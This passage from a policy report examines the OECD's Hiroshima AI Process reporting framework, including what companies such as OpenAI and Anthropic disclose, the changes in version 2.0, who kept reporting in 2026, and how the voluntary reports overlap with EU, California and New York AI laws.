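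Ordinary delay and the EU's decision to ratify alone seem to explain most of the slow pace so far, but American disengagement could matter more later. Hoxtell thought in November 2025 that the treaty would probably get enough ratifications to enter into force, but was less sure that it would get enough for meaningful follow-up. Four small European states could bring the treaty into force without the US. Canada, Japan and the UK have much larger AI industries and closer ties to the US, and they may see less reason to join a treaty that the US has no plans to ratify.

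## What do companies disclose under the Hiroshima framework, and have they kept reporting?

Companies have kept reporting under the Hiroshima framework while the Framework Convention is still awaiting ratifications. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports, including new ones from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the change in US policy has not stopped three of the best-known American developers from reporting. It is less clear how much anyone learns from the reports.

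### How a report gets published

An organisation can file a report if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that works with the OECD) or in another country that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. This rules out developers based in China. The first version of the form had 39 questions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The questions covered risk assessment, security, public documentation, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and wider social benefits. Most were open-ended, with no page limit. The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the form would take three to four hours, but the finished reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

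Under the first version's rules, set out in the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation had to attest that its answers were accurate and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff checked that the organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links, but not whether its answers were true. The OECD then published the report in full and listed the organisation under a "HAIP Brand", which was neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code of Conduct.

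The OECD could remove an organisation from the brand listing if its actions did not match its report. But OECD staff did not check the substance of reports, so they would have had to learn of a mismatch from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee. According to the disclaimer on the OECD's *Browse Reports* page, the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit.

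### What one answer reveals

The form's first question was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it releases a model that reaches "High", or further develops one that reaches "Critical". The company also uses "defined risk thresholds" to sort risks more generally into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable.

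In its answer, OpenAI states that it has thresholds, describes what is supposed to happen when a model crosses one, and names the harms it has in mind, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It calls the thresholds "defined" but gives no definition, so readers can't tell how capable a model must be to count as "High". It also does not say what makes a safeguard sufficient, who decides, or whether any model had reached either level.

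OpenAI gives fuller definitions in its Preparedness Framework, a separate public document mentioned in the answer. But the company can revise that document at any time, and it released a new version on 15 April 2025, the day it filed the report.

Some of OpenAI's other answers are more useful. It reported that more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, had examined its GPT-4o model before release. It also said it had worked with two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo, and with the US and UK government AI safety institutes, so an outsider could at least ask those organisations what they did.

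Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question about risk classification with one sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, and it handles most of the other questions the same way. Anthropic was not necessarily hiding anything, since the hub does contain substantive information. For example, it says Anthropic will add security and deployment safeguards when its models reach certain capability thresholds. But a reader who wants to compare Anthropic with OpenAI has to rely on other documents, which may have changed since.

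About a third of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed relied heavily on links. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones. Few reports included figures such as error rates, and most did not distinguish measures already in use from those the organisation was planning or testing.

### The OECD's analysis of the first round

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covers 20 organisations and presents its findings as "preliminary insights". The main ones, according to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, were:

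- On risk evaluation, organisations combined measurements with expert judgement, and many tested their systems by attacking them. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced methods.
- On content provenance, meaning ways to trace where a piece of content came from, most organisations told users when AI was involved. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and cryptographic signatures, but few organisations had adopted them.
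- On incidents, organisations described response plans and work with others in their industry. The OECD also saw a greater willingness to share lessons from failures.

The analysis is based on self-reports from organisations that volunteered. Its finding on provenance is fairly convincing, because companies have little reason to understate their use of watermarks. Its finding on sharing lessons from failures is weaker, because a company can say it is willing to share them without disclosing any failure.

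Sources give different totals for the first round, and the filing dates explain most of the differences. The OECD had 19 reports when it announced the first batch in *A milestone in international AI transparency* in April 2025. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed in May, bringing the total to the 20 covered in the 2025 analysis. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and Abeja filed in October and November, making the 24 that Bogen and colleagues reviewed. Infosys, an Indian IT company, filed the 25th on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes all 25 as part of the 2025 analysis, but five were filed after the analysis came out.

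The reports were hard to compare because organisations interpreted the task differently. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 reports described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI systems and six mainly as users, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) also attributes the wide variation to the form's lack of structure.

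Participants nevertheless objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, telling the OECD that it could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo met the same resistance when they interviewed 11 participants and proposed a scoring system. The objection is partly reasonable while nobody verifies the answers, because a ranking would reward the best-written reports and penalise companies that admitted to weaknesses. But companies with weak practices also benefit if nobody compares the reports, and customers who cannot tell good reports from bad ones have little reason to read any.

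Several participants said that preparing the report had clarified who was responsible for what within their organisations and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These accounts are almost the only evidence that the first round changed anything within companies, and they are also self-reported.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), organisations from seven countries had tested it, and one aim was to attract smaller firms. Respondents now first state whether they develop models, build applications on them, or deploy AI systems in their own work. Labels on each question show which of these groups should answer it. For instance, the question about training data sources is mainly for model developers, while the privacy question is for all three groups.

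In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, most questions now offer boxes to tick, followed by space for an explanation. An organisation can tick separate boxes for testing by its own staff and by outsiders, and then indicate whether a government AI safety institute took part. A new question covers AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence. Organisations that develop or deploy them can tick boxes for limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and activity logs. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", though companies may be reluctant to say so publicly.

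The checkboxes make the answers easier to count, but they don't show how much work a company did, because one that tests every model for months can tick the same box as one that ran a single short test.

The new form covers risk thresholds more directly. In Question 1A, organisations are asked how they define the point at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", and are invited to give examples. But those without formal thresholds can describe their decision process instead, and nobody has to give a figure, so OpenAI's 2025 answer would probably still be sufficient.

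Version 2.0 also creates a small link between the two instruments by listing the Framework Convention among the standards and practices that an organisation can say it uses. The convention is an odd choice for a company because it does not bind companies.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), most of them at MIT, regard version 2.0 as an improvement but see a basic gap, because organisations do not have to disclose which AI risks they face or which of their safeguards addresses which risk. A company could therefore complete the form by describing its procedures without naming any of its own risks. The researchers point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as an existing alternative. It requires an organisation to list every control and justify including or excluding it.

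The criticism is slightly harsh on question 1A, where a careful company could supply much of the missing information. But companies do seem to leave out important risks when they can choose what to disclose. The researchers examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some safeguards but rarely connected them to a particular risk. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed.

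### Who has kept reporting

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports from that year, up from 25 in the first round. Sixteen of the 25 first-round participants had reported again, apparently including Google.

| Developer | First-round report | Report in 2026 (by 30 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | October |
| Google | April 2025 | October (apparently) |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | October |
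| OpenAI | April 2025 | October |
| SoftBank | April 2025 | None |
| Amazon | October 2025 | None |
| Cohere | None | October |
| Mistral AI | None | None |
| Meta | None | None |

Pledges were a poor guide to who would report. By 29 May 2026, more than 50 organisations had promised a report under version 2.0, but only about 20 had delivered by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not, while Anthropic filed a report without being on the list of pledges. Amazon may be late again. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, it had also promised a first-round report, which it filed six months after the April 2025 deadline. The OECD now only "invites" organisations to update their reports each year, so there is no penalty for being late.

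Seven US organisations reported in the first round and seven in 2026, so there is no sign that US participation has fallen. But even the first reports came after Trump took office. Without an earlier baseline, these numbers cannot show whether more companies would have joined under a president who encouraged them to.

Most of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026. No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten did in 2026. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. Their reports may help their customers but add little to what the public knows about the most capable models. The framework is becoming a more general register of organisations that use AI.

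The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, which it had apparently not published by early December. The delay is not alarming, since the first analysis was also late: the OECD promised it for June 2025 and published it that September. Until the new analysis appears, there is little evidence on whether version 2.0 has made the answers more informative or only tidier.

### What governments have done to support it

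The Trump administration has joined G7 texts that support the framework, but it seems never to have endorsed it separately. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* collects the relevant passages. G7 leaders planned at their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, to use the results of the Hiroshima Process "to foster trust" in AI. G7 digital ministers, meeting in Montréal that December, recognised the framework's role in accountability and transparency and noted "the interest in its continued uptake". They welcomed version 2.0 in May 2026.

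Joint texts like these are only weak evidence of American enthusiasm. In the OECD's summary *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), ministers from the Global Partnership on AI list wider participation in the framework among their priorities, but this is also weak evidence because the summary does not single out any government's position. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments could give companies a stronger reason to report by considering the reports when they buy AI systems. The US government does not appear to have done this.

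The US administration does not appear to have announced what it will do with the Hiroshima Process during its G7 presidency in 2027. It could let the subject drop from the agenda without rejecting it. The OECD could still collect reports, and Japan has built support outside the G7 through the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026. But a year of indifference from the United States, the OECD's largest funder, would make it harder to persuade more companies to take part.

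### Do binding laws make the reports redundant?

New laws for the largest developers now partly overlap with the Hiroshima framework. In the EU, companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and in California frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency. The Californian reports are not public (Saeri et al.), but the state's law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. It prohibits materially false statements about that framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

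The documents OpenAI has to publish by law are therefore a better starting point for finding its thresholds than its Hiroshima report. A false statement in those documents can lead to a fine, while the worst consequence under the Hiroshima framework is removal from a list. On the most severe risks, the voluntary reports of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now add almost nothing to what they must publish by law.

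The laws should also make those reports easier to write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, defines risks such as loss of control and harmful manipulation, both of which also appear in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI could reuse much of that material in its answer to question 1A. Version 2.0 makes this simple by including the EU code among the standards a company can tick. Hersey noticed that even in the first round, companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

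Supporters of the framework see the overlap as an advantage. In 2026 posts for the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* series, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter treat version 2.0 and the EU's rules as complementary, and Paula Goldman of Salesforce presents the framework as a way to reduce fragmentation in AI governance. A single report would save companies work if it satisfied several regulators, but the OECD's disclaimer states that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so companies still have to make every filing the law requires.

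The voluntary reports add more information where these laws do not apply. The Californian and New York laws do not cover most businesses that build applications or deploy other companies' models, and Saeri and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not require companies to report publicly on the AI risks they face. Many of the companies that began reporting in 2026 are businesses of this kind, and the OECD's form may be the only standard place for them to describe what they do about AI risks.

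It is unclear whether such descriptions change what companies do. The best evidence that Saeri and colleagues offer comes from climate policy. When the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. This supports making disclosure compulsory. CAIDP, which belongs to the Friends Group's community of partner organisations, similarly urged G7 leaders in June 2025 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Framework Convention, though it welcomed the first company reports.
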